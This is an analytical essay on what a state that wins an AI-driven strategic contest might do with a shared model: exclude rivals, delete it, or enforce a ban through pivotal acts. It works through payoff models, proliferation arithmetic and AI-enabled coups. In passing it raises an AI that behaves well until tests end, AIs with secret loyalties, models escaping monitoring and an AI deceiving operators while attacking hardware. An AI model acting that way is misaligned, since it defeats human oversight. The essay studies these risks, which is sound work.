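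But filters can fail. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), a Reuters story, the US order of June 2026 followed a report of such a failure. Anthropic understood that the government believed there was a way to bypass the safeguard that stopped Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow method, and it did not think this justified recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people.

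The order also shows what k can include, since both American and foreign customers lost access to the models. If clumsy exclusion permanently deprived A of half the AI's further usefulness, the payoff from exclusion in the model would be 0.90, slightly below that from removal. ENISA's loss of access suggests a further drawback, since allies that depend on the AI may resent exclusion as much as rivals do.

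On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft proposal to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the draft would ban exports of AI agents designed for highly sensitive settings, such as national defence, and of the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data. Models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the numerical settings a model acquires in training) or with certain world-leading capabilities could face restrictions. The commerce ministry's reasons included preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control.

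The Chinese proposals cover the overseas deployment of restricted models but not access through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A foreign company could keep using such a model as a customer of a service in China. This arrangement is useful for a state that might later want to exclude others, because the state earns money and goodwill from foreign users in the meantime without giving them copies it could never recall.

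Neither the US order nor the Chinese draft required anyone to delete a model. This is reasonable evidence that governments worried about an AI's power try to exclude others from it before removing it. It is weaker evidence about what a winner would do, because a winner could lose far more from a leak and would have fewer competitors to fall behind if it gave up the AI.

### Reasons to keep the AI

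Defence is probably the strongest reason for A to keep the AI. An AI that can find flaws in a rival's software can also find them in A's own, which is why Anthropic gave its restricted models to cyberdefenders. If A deletes the AI and another party later obtains an equivalent, A will have to face an AI-assisted attack without comparable help. In the model, the chance that a rival overtakes A after removal is only 0.05. If losing the AI's help with defence raised that chance to 0.28, removal would be no better for A than leaving the AI open.

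A may also need the AI in order to keep what it has won. The formula for removal assumes that A keeps all of V after removing the AI. This is plausible if A's advantage comes from weapons it has already built or rivals it has already disarmed, but much less so if A needs the AI every day to detect secret weapons programmes or run its own forces. If only 80 per cent of V survived, A's payoff from removal would be 0.73, barely more than from leaving the AI open and far less than from excluding others.

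The incentive to remove the AI also depends on a dispute that RAND describes, over whether an early economic advantage erodes or entrenches itself. If A's advantage lasts only while it innovates faster than its rivals, deleting the AI may be the quickest way to lose it. If the advantage has become self-reinforcing, removal is less of a risk to A, but so is B's access. A has the most reason to remove the AI when its lead would survive the removal but not B's continued access.

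An AI that can win a strategic contest can probably also speed up research, medicine and industry, and a winner that expects to stay in power would have a long time to enjoy the results. If these gains are as large as the gain from victory, b is 1, and excluding others is worth 1.75 to the winner, compared with 0.93 for removing the AI. A small b makes sense mainly if the AI has a narrow strategic use, such as designing one kind of weapon, or if the winner has other AI systems that are nearly as good for ordinary work.

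The model counts the benefits and risks of further use once, but in reality they would build up over time. Suppose each year of exclusive use brings a 1 per cent chance of loss of control, which would lower A's payoff by 2, and raises the chance that a rival overtakes A by 1 percentage point, which would lower it by 1. The expected loss is 0.03 a year. If the AI is worth 0.06 to A in the first year and half as much in each year that follows, A should keep it for the first year, will be indifferent in the second and should delete it before the third. A winner might therefore exclude others at first and remove the AI only after getting most of the use out of it.

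Another advantage of starting with exclusion is that A can reverse it. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the US government reversed its restrictions in June after a Commerce Department review.

The model gives a value for testing the AI before deciding whether to remove it. Suppose A thinks the chance of loss of control is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.21. At the average of 0.11, exclusion and removal both give A a payoff of 0.93. If A excludes the others and then tests the AI, it can keep the AI if the chance turns out to be 0.01, and gets 1.13. If the chance turns out to be 0.21, A can delete the AI and get 0.88, which is less than 0.93 because excluding the others also reduced its payoff. On average A gets 1.005, so learning before deciding is worth 0.075.

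This assumes that A can test the AI safely and that the results are accurate. A capable AI might behave well until the tests end, or B might steal the weights during testing. Loss of control and theft may be as hard to reverse as deletion, so a winner that thought either was imminent would gain little by waiting.

A could also switch the AI off and keep one encrypted copy of the weights offline. This would end the risk of loss of control while the copy stayed in storage, and A could restart the AI if a new enemy appeared. But a rival might steal the copy, or a faction inside A might restart it. If storage cost as much as removal and raised the chance that a rival overtook A from 0.05 to 0.08, A's payoff would be 0.90, so A would give up 0.03 compared with removal to keep the option of restarting the AI.

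## What later actors might do with the AI

A winner may want to keep the AI from later actors to protect its own position, because someone could use the AI to overtake it. Or it may want to protect everybody, itself included, from a user who would cause a catastrophe, for instance by designing an epidemic. Whatever its real motive, the winner would probably say in public that it was preventing misuse. China's commerce ministry gave that reason for its draft export limits, but a government that only wanted to hold back its rivals could have given the same reason.

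One test of A's motive is whether it would also give up its own use of the AI. A winner that cares only about its position will usually want to keep using the AI, but one that fears misuse has to consider that its own officials or next government might misuse it.

The test isn't conclusive. A might honestly believe that it needs the AI to detect and stop other people's attacks, and a selfish winner might destroy the AI because it can't prevent rivals from stealing it. Suppose B at first thinks the two motives are equally likely. B also thinks the probability that A will give up the AI is 0.6 if A fears misuse and 0.2 if A is guarding its position. If A gives up the AI, B should raise its probability that A fears misuse from 0.5 to 0.75. If A keeps the AI, B should lower it to about 0.33.

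B can learn more about A's aims from which uses A forbids. To prevent a catastrophe, A would have to block dangerous uses such as weapon design, and it could let outsiders inspect its own work with the AI. If A also stops B from using the AI for medicine and manufacturing, it is probably trying to keep B weak.

### How the most ruthless holder could decide the outcome

Alignment research tries to make AIs do what people intend. Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, assumes that this research succeeds and argues that disaster may follow anyway, because of what people will tell their AIs to do. His argument has six steps:

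1. The first highly capable AIs will follow orders. The people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's, and an AI that follows instructions is probably easier to build than one that serves humanity as a whole.
2. The first people to control such an AI probably won't stop others from getting one. If AI improves fairly slowly, they would have to sabotage rival projects through software and then monitor everybody. This might fail or start a nuclear war, and they may not have the nerve to try.
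3. Such AIs therefore spread, and they soon become able to improve themselves repeatedly.
4. Any holder can then order its AI to hide, build factories that build more factories, make itself more intelligent and invent new weapons. The factories could be underground or far from Earth.
5. Whoever attacks first probably wins, because the hidden AI's intelligence and weaponry grow exponentially.
6. Decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the most ruthless holder attacks first and controls the future.

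Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma that many players play only once, while more players keep joining. He says the only long-term prize goes to the most vicious player.

With a shared AI, the spread that Herd predicts has already happened by the time A wins. But his argument is weaker for later actors who face an established winner than for a crowd of equals. Since A can police its rivals, a later actor would have to become strong enough to beat A before A noticed.

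One commenter on the essay argued that if the first attack wins, an early attack could also stop everyone else from getting the AI, so stopping the spread can't be as hard as Herd suggests. Herd replied that a successful attack can still be bloody and dangerous, so decent people might put it off until somebody worse carried it out.

After the discussion, he added a note to the essay changing his prediction. The danger now seemed so obvious, he wrote, that the first groups to control such AIs would probably try to stop the spread, even at considerable risk. He also thought humanity could survive for a while, but not indefinitely, if a few governments each controlled a superintelligence. None of the commenters' solutions seemed workable to him. He hoped instead that the first people to consult a superhuman AI would declare a worldwide ban on developing and spreading such systems, share the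 benefits broadly and enforce the ban with as little force as possible. Later they could use their AI to build one that served good values without taking orders from anyone.

This revised view supports exclusion more than removal, at least at first, because the winner needs the AI to enforce the ban.

### The arithmetic of many holders

Herd gives no probabilities, but a simple formula shows why the number of holders matters. If each holder has a chance p of causing a catastrophe, its chance of not causing one is 1 − p. If there are n holders and their choices are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is

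1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each holder independently has a 1 per cent chance of doing this, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent with 10 holders, 50 per cent with 69 and 63 per cent with 100.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) applies the same reasoning over time. If E holders each have a chance P per year of ending civilisation, the chance that civilisation survives for y years is (1 − P)^(E × y). Sotos's later paper, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), gives an example in which 3,000 molecular biologists each have a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation in any given year, so civilisation has an even chance of lasting 231 years.

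Under these formulas, if A excludes 99 of 100 holders, the total risk over one period falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent, and removing the AI would eliminate only the remaining percentage point. Fear of misuse is therefore a much better argument for exclusion than for removal if A is no more dangerous than anyone else and the period is short. Excluding only a few holders achieves little, since going from 100 to 99 lowers the risk by less than half a percentage point.

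The argument for removal is stronger for a winner that expects to rule for generations, because over that time its own risk of causing a catastrophe is not negligible. Sotos's formula multiplies the number of holders by the number of years, so one holder that has the AI for 100 years is as dangerous as 100 holders that have it for one year. If the 1 per cent is an annual figure, A alone would have an even chance of causing a catastrophe within 69 years.

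Sotos counts people as holders only if they can make or obtain the weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. Although nuclear weapon designs are comparatively well known, he estimates that only about two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, could end civilisation with nuclear weapons. Similarly, if the shared AI had a hundred customers, only a few might have the laboratories, money or weapons to cause a catastrophe. A better AI could raise that number by making some of those resources unnecessary.

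### Are the holders independent?

Sotos states that his model treats the holders as independent, which is a doubtful assumption for people who use the same AI and watch one another closely. The table uses illustrative figures to show how much the result for 100 holders depends on this assumption.

| Assumption about the 100 holders | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Independent, 1% each | 63% |
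| One common safeguard with a 10% chance of failing; if it fails, 10% each | 10% |
| 99 who would never cause a catastrophe and one who certainly would | 100% |
| Fear of the others raises each holder's chance to 2% | 87% |
| Deterrence lowers each holder's chance to 0.1% | about 10% |

If all holders share one safeguard, such as a filter that stops the AI from designing weapons, each holder's overall chance of causing a catastrophe is still 1 per cent (a 10 per cent chance that the filter fails, multiplied by a 10 per cent chance that the holder then causes a catastrophe). But no holder can cause one unless the filter fails, so the total risk can't exceed 10 per cent. This is an advantage of one hosted AI over many separate ones. If the filter does fail, however, at least one catastrophe is almost certain among 100 holders.

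Differences between holders raise the overall risk instead. A group with 99 harmless members and one determined killer has the same average risk as the original group, but the killer alone makes the catastrophe certain. Sotos makes the same point about someone who acquires a technology specifically to end civilisation. Herd worries about ruthless holders for the same reason, since a larger group is more likely to include one.

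Rendall and colleagues argue that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and its capabilities can't be tested precisely, so two sides could go to war with each expecting to win. If each holder's fear grows with the number of possible attackers, the simple formula understates the danger of having many holders.

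### Defence, deterrence and advice

Some objections to Herd's argument concern the advantage of striking first. A commenter accepted that attackers may have the advantage in biotechnology but doubted that they do in most other areas. If everybody has a powerful AI, the defenders do too, and they have far more resources than a lone attacker. Their factories can also grow exponentially.

Herd replied that the attacker would probably start growing first, because the worst holder would not share decent people's reluctance to turn the Moon, let alone the Earth, into a military factory. He also thought attackers have a physical advantage, because releasing a lot of energy in one place is much easier than building something to withstand it. But he accepted that the overall balance is unknown and that the scenario needs more careful thought.

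Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, also find the balance uncertain. They point out that attackers can ignore laws that defenders must obey, and may need to win in only one area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. If defence had a 95 per cent chance of holding in each of ten independent areas, it would have only about a 60 per cent chance of holding in all of them. They recommend several layers of defence so that one can stop what another misses. A successful attack in one area would also have to be large enough to defeat everyone, which would be hard against a winner with a decisive advantage.

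Another objection is that more holders might strengthen deterrence. Herd took limited comfort from the nuclear standoff because it has involved only nine countries. A commenter answered that every additional armed state makes retaliation more certain, and that an aggressor would face a coalition of everyone who wanted to survive. The commenter also thought a one-shot prisoner's dilemma was a poor model of a world where the same parties meet repeatedly.

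Herd granted that more nuclear powers might strengthen nuclear deterrence. But he thought that a person with a self-improving AI could expect to survive an attack on everyone else and prosper afterwards, which no nuclear power can expect today. An attack might be too subtle to trace, and an AI with its own factories would have little need for allies. He did think recreating the threat of mutual destruction might be workable. To make 100 holders as safe as 10, deterrence would have to cut each holder's chance of causing a catastrophe from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Deterrence might achieve that with governments that have cities to lose, but it wouldn't deter someone who doesn't mind dying.

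A more hopeful objection is that if a contest for total victory would obviously end in disaster, and cooperation would be better for the typical participant, each holder's AI would presumably tell its user so. Herd hoped that this was right but was unsure that cooperation would be better. Good advice solves the problem only if the holders would all prefer restraint once they trusted one another. In a true prisoner's dilemma, an honest AI would advise its user to attack. Advice that suits the typical holder also may not suit the most ruthless one, who is the one that matters in Herd's argument.

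Another proposal was to divide the gains from a fast-growing economy so that everyone had more to lose from a war. Herd agreed that this would reduce the temptation to strike first and might stabilise relations among a few holders. But he did not expect it to restrain teenagers and malcontents if the AI continued to spread.

### When the winner is the danger

The winner, rather than a later actor, may be the one who misuses the AI. The research group Forethought warns in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. It thinks heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to do this. They are also the people most likely to be in charge of a winning side. Forethought identifies three risk factors: exclusive access by a few people to the abilities needed for a coup,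 a workforce of AIs loyal only to an institution's leaders, and secret loyalties that are hard to detect.

Excluding other countries gives A that exclusive access, at least relative to them, and the danger within A grows as fewer of its own people can use the AI. Forethought recommends more oversight of AI projects and advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. A single shared AI lacks this protection, because if somebody had given it a secret loyalty, every user would depend on the same compromised system.

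*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how people with privileged or secret access to leading AIs could use them to persuade key decision-makers, and how automating the functions of the state could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. It suggests that spreading AI capabilities more widely could help preserve checks on power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious, and considers neither concentrating nor spreading these capabilities automatically safe. It argues that concentrated power alone doesn't amount to a catastrophe, and that a convincing account must also explain why the available ways of correcting abuses would fail. Part of that explanation after a decisive victory is that no rival can correct A from outside, so only A's own courts, legislators, soldiers and officials could still do so.

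In 2026 Herd debated a pseudonymous opponent on whether control of AI should be concentrated or dispersed. The opponent argued from history that people suffer more when their rulers have more power over them. King Leopold II, for example, was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese, over whom he had more power. A ruler whose AI made his subjects' labour unnecessary might still treat them badly, as the early United States treated Native Americans, whose labour it did not need. He would also want an AI that never contradicted him, so it could not be relied on for wise advice. The opponent also argued that if many people had AIs instead, one person's AI could cure a virus that another had made in a basement, and the authorities' stronger AIs could detect larger weapons.

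Herd replied that no past ruler had been truly secure. Rulers feared overthrow, competed for wealth and got bad information from frightened advisers. Someone with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would be free of these pressures, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. Herd believed most people wish others more good than harm, and that secure power would probably make them better over time. He put the risk of a truly horrible outcome at 1 to 10 per cent under the individuals most likely to gain control. He considered wide access to such an AI more dangerous because every new weapon would need an effective defence. The alternative would be to watch everyone closely enough to prevent the weapons, which would again concentrate power in whoever did the watching.

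Herd's range can be compared with the combined risk from many holders. A single ruler with a 10 per cent chance of producing a horrible outcome is slightly more dangerous than ten independent holders with a 1 per cent chance each, so concentration would reduce the risk only if there were at least eleven holders. If the ruler's chance were 1 per cent, concentration would be safer than having even two such holders. This comparison treats a lasting tyranny and a catastrophic attack as equally bad, which many people would dispute.

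Neither debater has direct evidence, since nobody has ever held this kind of power. Leopold wanted rubber and the United States wanted land, so Herd can fairly attribute those abuses to competition for resources. But he accepts that psychological research supports his own view only indirectly. His optimism also depends on A being secure, and after defeating B, A may fear revenge, theft and its own generals. Herd expects rulers to behave badly under those conditions.

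Both debaters would prefer that nobody build an obedient AI this powerful. For a winner, removing the AI comes closest to this, because neither A's leaders nor any later actor could then misuse it. But removal could still leave everyone else at the winner's mercy, because A would keep the weapons, territory and influence it had already won, while B would lose a tool that might have helped it resist.

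## Why destroying one system may not be enough

Suppose A and B share one hosted AI, and A wins and then deletes every copy of the weights. This protects A only until somebody builds another AI as good. B still has its chips, its engineers and the published research that both sides relied on. It may also have saved thousands of the AI's answers. And it now knows that such an AI can win a strategic contest, which it could only suspect before.

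### What removal leaves behind

A can confiscate B's chips, although B also needs them for ordinary computing. A can do much less about what B's engineers know. They remember which training methods worked and which failed, and A would have to employ them, watch them or forbid their work to keep them from using that knowledge.

Developers guard some of their methods closely. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anyone rebuilding a system without such secrets would presumably need more time or computing power.

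Secrecy may not delay a rebuilder for long, however. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, points out that a clever enough person or AI can rediscover a technological secret without stealing anything. Its example is public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange encrypted messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The British intelligence agency GCHQ discovered it and kept it secret, and years later outsiders who did not know that anyone had succeeded rediscovered and published it. B would know that the destroyed system had once been built, so it would be less likely to give up than they were.

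B could also train a new model on answers it saved from the old one, a technique called distillation. Or it could take a weaker model that A had not bothered to delete and improve it through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures for three of Anthropic's older models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. They were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capability. The comparison is rough because the test settings varied, but it suggests that an ordinary model could be a useful starting point for B.

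### How fast others catch up

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a rough measure of how fast capability spreads. The research group Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026 they lagged the best closed models by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. Its earlier estimate was three months. The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity, which may matter more to A. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a similar estimate of four to seven months from a British government institute.

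A rebuilder would probably need more than a few months. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) observes that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. The open developers also had leading models to learn from and nobody trying to stop them, while a rebuilder would have neither advantage. But the short lag means other developers may already be close to an equivalent AI on the day A wins. If A spends half a year consolidating its victory, it may have several systems to remove instead of one.

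These lags describe developers with plenty of chips. A poorer rebuilder has to wait until better training methods bring the necessary computing power, or compute, within its reach. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how quickly that happens. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score for each model, C, and related it to F, the number of arithmetic operations in the model's training:

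C = k log F + b.

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the training methods. The average k was 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. If C stays the same, log F can therefore fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, each year, which cuts the necessary compute by a factor of e^1.77, or about six. An AI that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years, a 36-fold reduction.

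The estimate is very uncertain, because the three Llama families imply anything from no reduction in compute to a 50-fold reduction per year, or up to 2,500-fold over two years. The 36-fold figure also holds only if the past rate continues after A's victory, when A might forbid the research behind it. But Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate, so B might be able to rebuild with less compute than the formula implies by training on its saved answers.

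Chips are getting cheaper too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. If the computing needed for training also falls sixfold a year, the cost of the chips for a rebuild falls about 61-fold in two years. For training methods, the paper uses an older, lower estimate of threefold a year, which would make the two-year reduction about 15-fold.

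*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, gives Anthropic's own record of how well its models predict text. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and he credited rapid progress in algorithms. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. He still considers compute an important foundation for AI research, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

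This is good evidence that a leading developer can reach the frontier with less compute than outsiders had assumed, but weaker evidence that a small rebuilder could. Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, and it has many chips for the experiments that improve its methods. Some improvements also work well only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A rebuilder with few chips would get little benefit from such a method.

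### Pivotal acts

To deny the AI to others for more than a few years, A has to stop them from building an equivalent, and deleting its own system does not do that. Stopping them brings A close to a pivotal act like Yudkowsky's example of burning all GPUs. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) quotes his reason for choosing this example, which is that burning the GPUs would stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later, while using an AI to improve public debate would not.

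A pivotal act is appealing partly because it might need only a limited AI, one that performs a single task and then stops. Its developers would not have to give it a complete set of good values or trust it to run the world. Yudkowsky warns that such an AI would still be dangerous. He argues that "there are no pivotal weak acts" because anything able to stop every other AGI project must be powerful, so its operators can't count on weakness to keep it safe.

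An AI built for a task that ends is also poorly suited to enforcing a permanent ban. It could disable the world's existing chips and switch itself off, but people would then build new chip factories. Critics of the GPU example have argued that disabling the chips would not be pivotal unless something also prevented this rebuilding. They add that every government would regard the responsible group as an enemy, so the group would need enough power to resist them all and would more or less have to become a government itself. A is in a better position than a laboratory because it already dominates its rivals. But if its dominance depends on the AI, it may lose the power to enforce a ban when the AI stops.

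### Who enforces the ban?

If A removes its own AI, it loses its best means of finding secret projects and judging what they can do. If it keeps the AI for this purpose, it has chosen exclusion and accepts all its risks. In the earlier example where leaky security made removal the best option, removal was worth only 0.08 more than exclusion, so exclusion would become the better option if enforcing a ban reduced the value of removal by more than that.

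Before deleting the AI, A could use it to find and disable every equivalent and to design an inspection system for people to run. That would help the inspectors at first, but they would later face training methods that did not exist when A deleted the AI. B would also have to trust A that the delay was temporary, because an outsider could not tell a winner that keeps the AI for one more year of enforcement from one that means to keep it forever.

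### Critch's objections

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objects to any group carrying out a pivotal act, or even intending to. He has in mind an AI company that plans for years to shut down all other AGI projects by force.

He expects such a plan to frighten the company's rivals. If a laboratory intends to burn the world's GPUs, others will fear that it will destroy the world by mistake. They will become more desperate to carry out their own version first, and they will take more risks to do it. They may also fear for their own safety, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong and injure people.

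The plan would harm the company too. Its staff would distrust outsiders, who would be reluctant to work with them. It would have to hire people willing to violate property laws and national borders, and its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might steal a copy of the AI and use it against the company. As the staff grew and changed, they would find it harder to trust one another. Once they had a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut them down or prepare a defence.

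Critch also thinks that using an AI to attack everyone else's hardware is dangerous in itself. An AI that plans or carries out such an attack could be deceiving its operators, or could have aims that conflict with humanity's in ways nobody has noticed.

Critch also finds a gap in the reasoning. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets every project continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he does not accept that the first group with a safe AGI must therefore use it to destroy the others' hardware. Well before that point, the group will probably have developed other surprising capabilities. It could show these to influential people who had doubted they were possible, and those people could help bring in regulation. Critch does think humanity should be able to disable runaway AI in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to be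 the ones preparing to do it.

Critch's alternative to a pivotal act is a pivotal process, in which many states and companies each make part of the change. He imagines a much more secure internet and a network of devices that can shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. A single institution that imposed these on everyone would be committing a pivotal act. But if different countries and companies designed, built and installed the parts, the world could reach the same outcome gradually and with less alarm. He thinks this would be safer and more practical, but he doesn't predict that it will succeed.

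### Replies to Critch

Several readers doubted that demonstrations would persuade governments to act. Governments have not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though plagues are much easier to understand than AI and less money is at stake. One reader added that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing it with persuading governments. The reader thought a group that aimed to act alone would be many times more likely to succeed, even allowing for the fear it caused. Critch replied that the reader was considering only the act and ignoring the years of preparation, when fear and panic would do the damage. Neither side had evidence for its estimate of the odds.

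Another reader proposed a compromise: nobody should found a company to commit a pivotal act, but a responsible group that finds itself able to commit one should do so. This need not speed up the race, because each responsible group would be just as happy for another to go first. The proposal works only if the groups agree on who is responsible, which may be possible among a few like-minded laboratories but is unlikely between rival states such as A and B.

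Yudkowsky replied that Critch's process sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. He explained that he had talked about burning all GPUs in order to be frank about how frightening any adequate measure would be. This is a strong reply to Critch's particular example, but it does not answer Critch's point about fear, because being frank about a frightening plan does not make a rival less afraid of it.

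If A announced before the race that it would delete the shared AI and ban any successor, B would expect a defeat to be permanent and would have more reason to hurry. Staying silent would help A only a little, since B can work out what a winner would want to do. Even after A has won, fear of a ban would give anyone who hopes to rebuild the AI a reason to start at once and in secret, before A's inspections become thorough.

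### Enforcement without the AI

A could delete the AI and rely on ordinary institutions, such as inspectors, courts, customs officers and a licensing system for chips. Large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, so they are fairly hard to hide. But as methods improve, smaller runs become dangerous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors must monitor either a growing share of the world's compute or a large share from the start.

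How long a ban can last without such an expansion depends on its safety margin. This margin is the compute needed to build an equivalent AI divided by the largest amount that inspectors would miss. If the compute needed shrinks by a factor of g each year, a margin of m lasts log m / log g years. The table applies this formula to several rates. The 1.5-fold rate is invented to represent a world in which the ban also stops most research on training methods.

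| Safety margin at the start | 1.5-fold a year | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | 50-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 100 | 11.4 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 1,000 | 17.0 years | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.8 years |

At a sixfold improvement a year, making the margin ten times as large adds only 1.3 years. With a margin of 100, slowing the improvement from sixfold to 1.5-fold a year adds almost nine years. A lasting ban would therefore have to restrict research as well as data centres, and research is harder to inspect because a few people can do much of it with modest equipment.

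Regulators already face a mild form of this problem. McCandlish warned that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some capable models, and Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, as 凤凰网 reports. If the computation needed for training keeps falling sixfold a year, the lower threshold will offset about fifteen months of progress.

Anthropic's figures also started an argument about international agreements. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called them really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make advances in training methods public, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every chip cluster large enough to use them. Another user concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

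A third user, Vladimir Nesov, was less alarmed. He pointed out that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest might have needed more. He guessed that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods from 2026 had since made training three times as efficient, so that matching it would still take 10²⁶. His correction is reasonable, but it rests on guesses about unpublished figures, and at the sixfold rate a threefold difference amounts to only about seven months.

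A might instead replace the AI with a limited monitoring system that can recognise dangerous training runs but can't plan a war. B would have less to fear from this than from the original AI. Readers of Critch's essay disagreed about whether such a system could be secure. One argued that it would have to process many kinds of data and receive regular updates, which would make it complex and therefore open to hacking. Another replied that engineers can make a system very hard to hack if its code is fixed and it has few inputs, but asked what signs of a rogue AI the system would look for. He also worried about false alarms, especially if the system took action on another country's territory. A simple monitor is easier to secure but easier to evade, while one capable enough to recognise unfamiliar kinds of AI might be worth stealing. Either would be safer if it could alert human inspectors but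 not shut anything down.

The remaining possibility is a treaty under which A, B and other states all give up the AI and inspect one another. Inspectors who enter B's data centres with B's consent are likely to see more than A's spies would, and other states would share the cost. Before deleting the AI, A could have it demonstrate the danger to other governments without harming anyone. Those governments could then choose a ban themselves, although the history of gain-of-function research is a reason not to count on them doing so.

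A treaty could also be based on tests of what models can do rather than on how much compute went into them. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic proposes that AI companies measure their models' final capabilities, how well the models can escape monitoring and how much of the work on new AI systems the models do, with independent evaluators who have access inside the companies. Such tests would still work as training became cheaper, but only on projects that the evaluators knew about. Pruet and colleagues warn that an adversary may find it essentially impossible to see advances made inside a small data centre.

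The number of possible builders depends on the resources required. If important capabilities need far more resources than anyone has invested so far, only the United States and perhaps China could reach them, and a treaty between the two governments might be enough to enforce a ban. If very few resources are needed, small groups could develop destabilising military capabilities, and inspectors would have to watch a large part of the world's computing for as long as the ban lasted.

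## How the loser's prospects drive the race

If B expects to lose the AI permanently after a defeat, coming second looks worse and B has more reason to race. In the earlier three-stage game, that expectation was enough to turn mutual restraint into a race.

That example changed the winner's payoff as well as the loser's. In several published models, one can change only the loser's payoff and see how much of the pressure to race comes from the fear of losing. None of them includes a shared AI or a winner who decides what to do with it. Applying them here means treating A's expected decision as one factor in how much a loser keeps.

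Exclusion and removal may not hurt B equally. B would probably fear exclusion more than removal if it expected A to use the AI against it, but would probably fear removal more if it expected A to share the AI's benefits.

### Enmity and safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, model teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. Each team has a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

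If the winner's AI works, each losing team gets a payoff of 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s and the follower lets it win, the follower can expect s(1 − e). To win instead, the follower must make up the gap by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, and winning at that level is worth about s − Δ. It therefore undercuts the leader if

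s − Δ > s(1 − e), or es > Δ.

To stay in front, the leader has to lower its own safety until undercutting no longer pays. Its safety is then

s = Δ/e,

or 1 if Δ is at least as large as e.

With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.5 when e is 0.4 and 0.2 when e is 1, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. The pressure also hurts the follower, whose expected payoff at e = 0.4 is 0.3, half of the 0.6 it would get if the leader felt safe enough to take every precaution.

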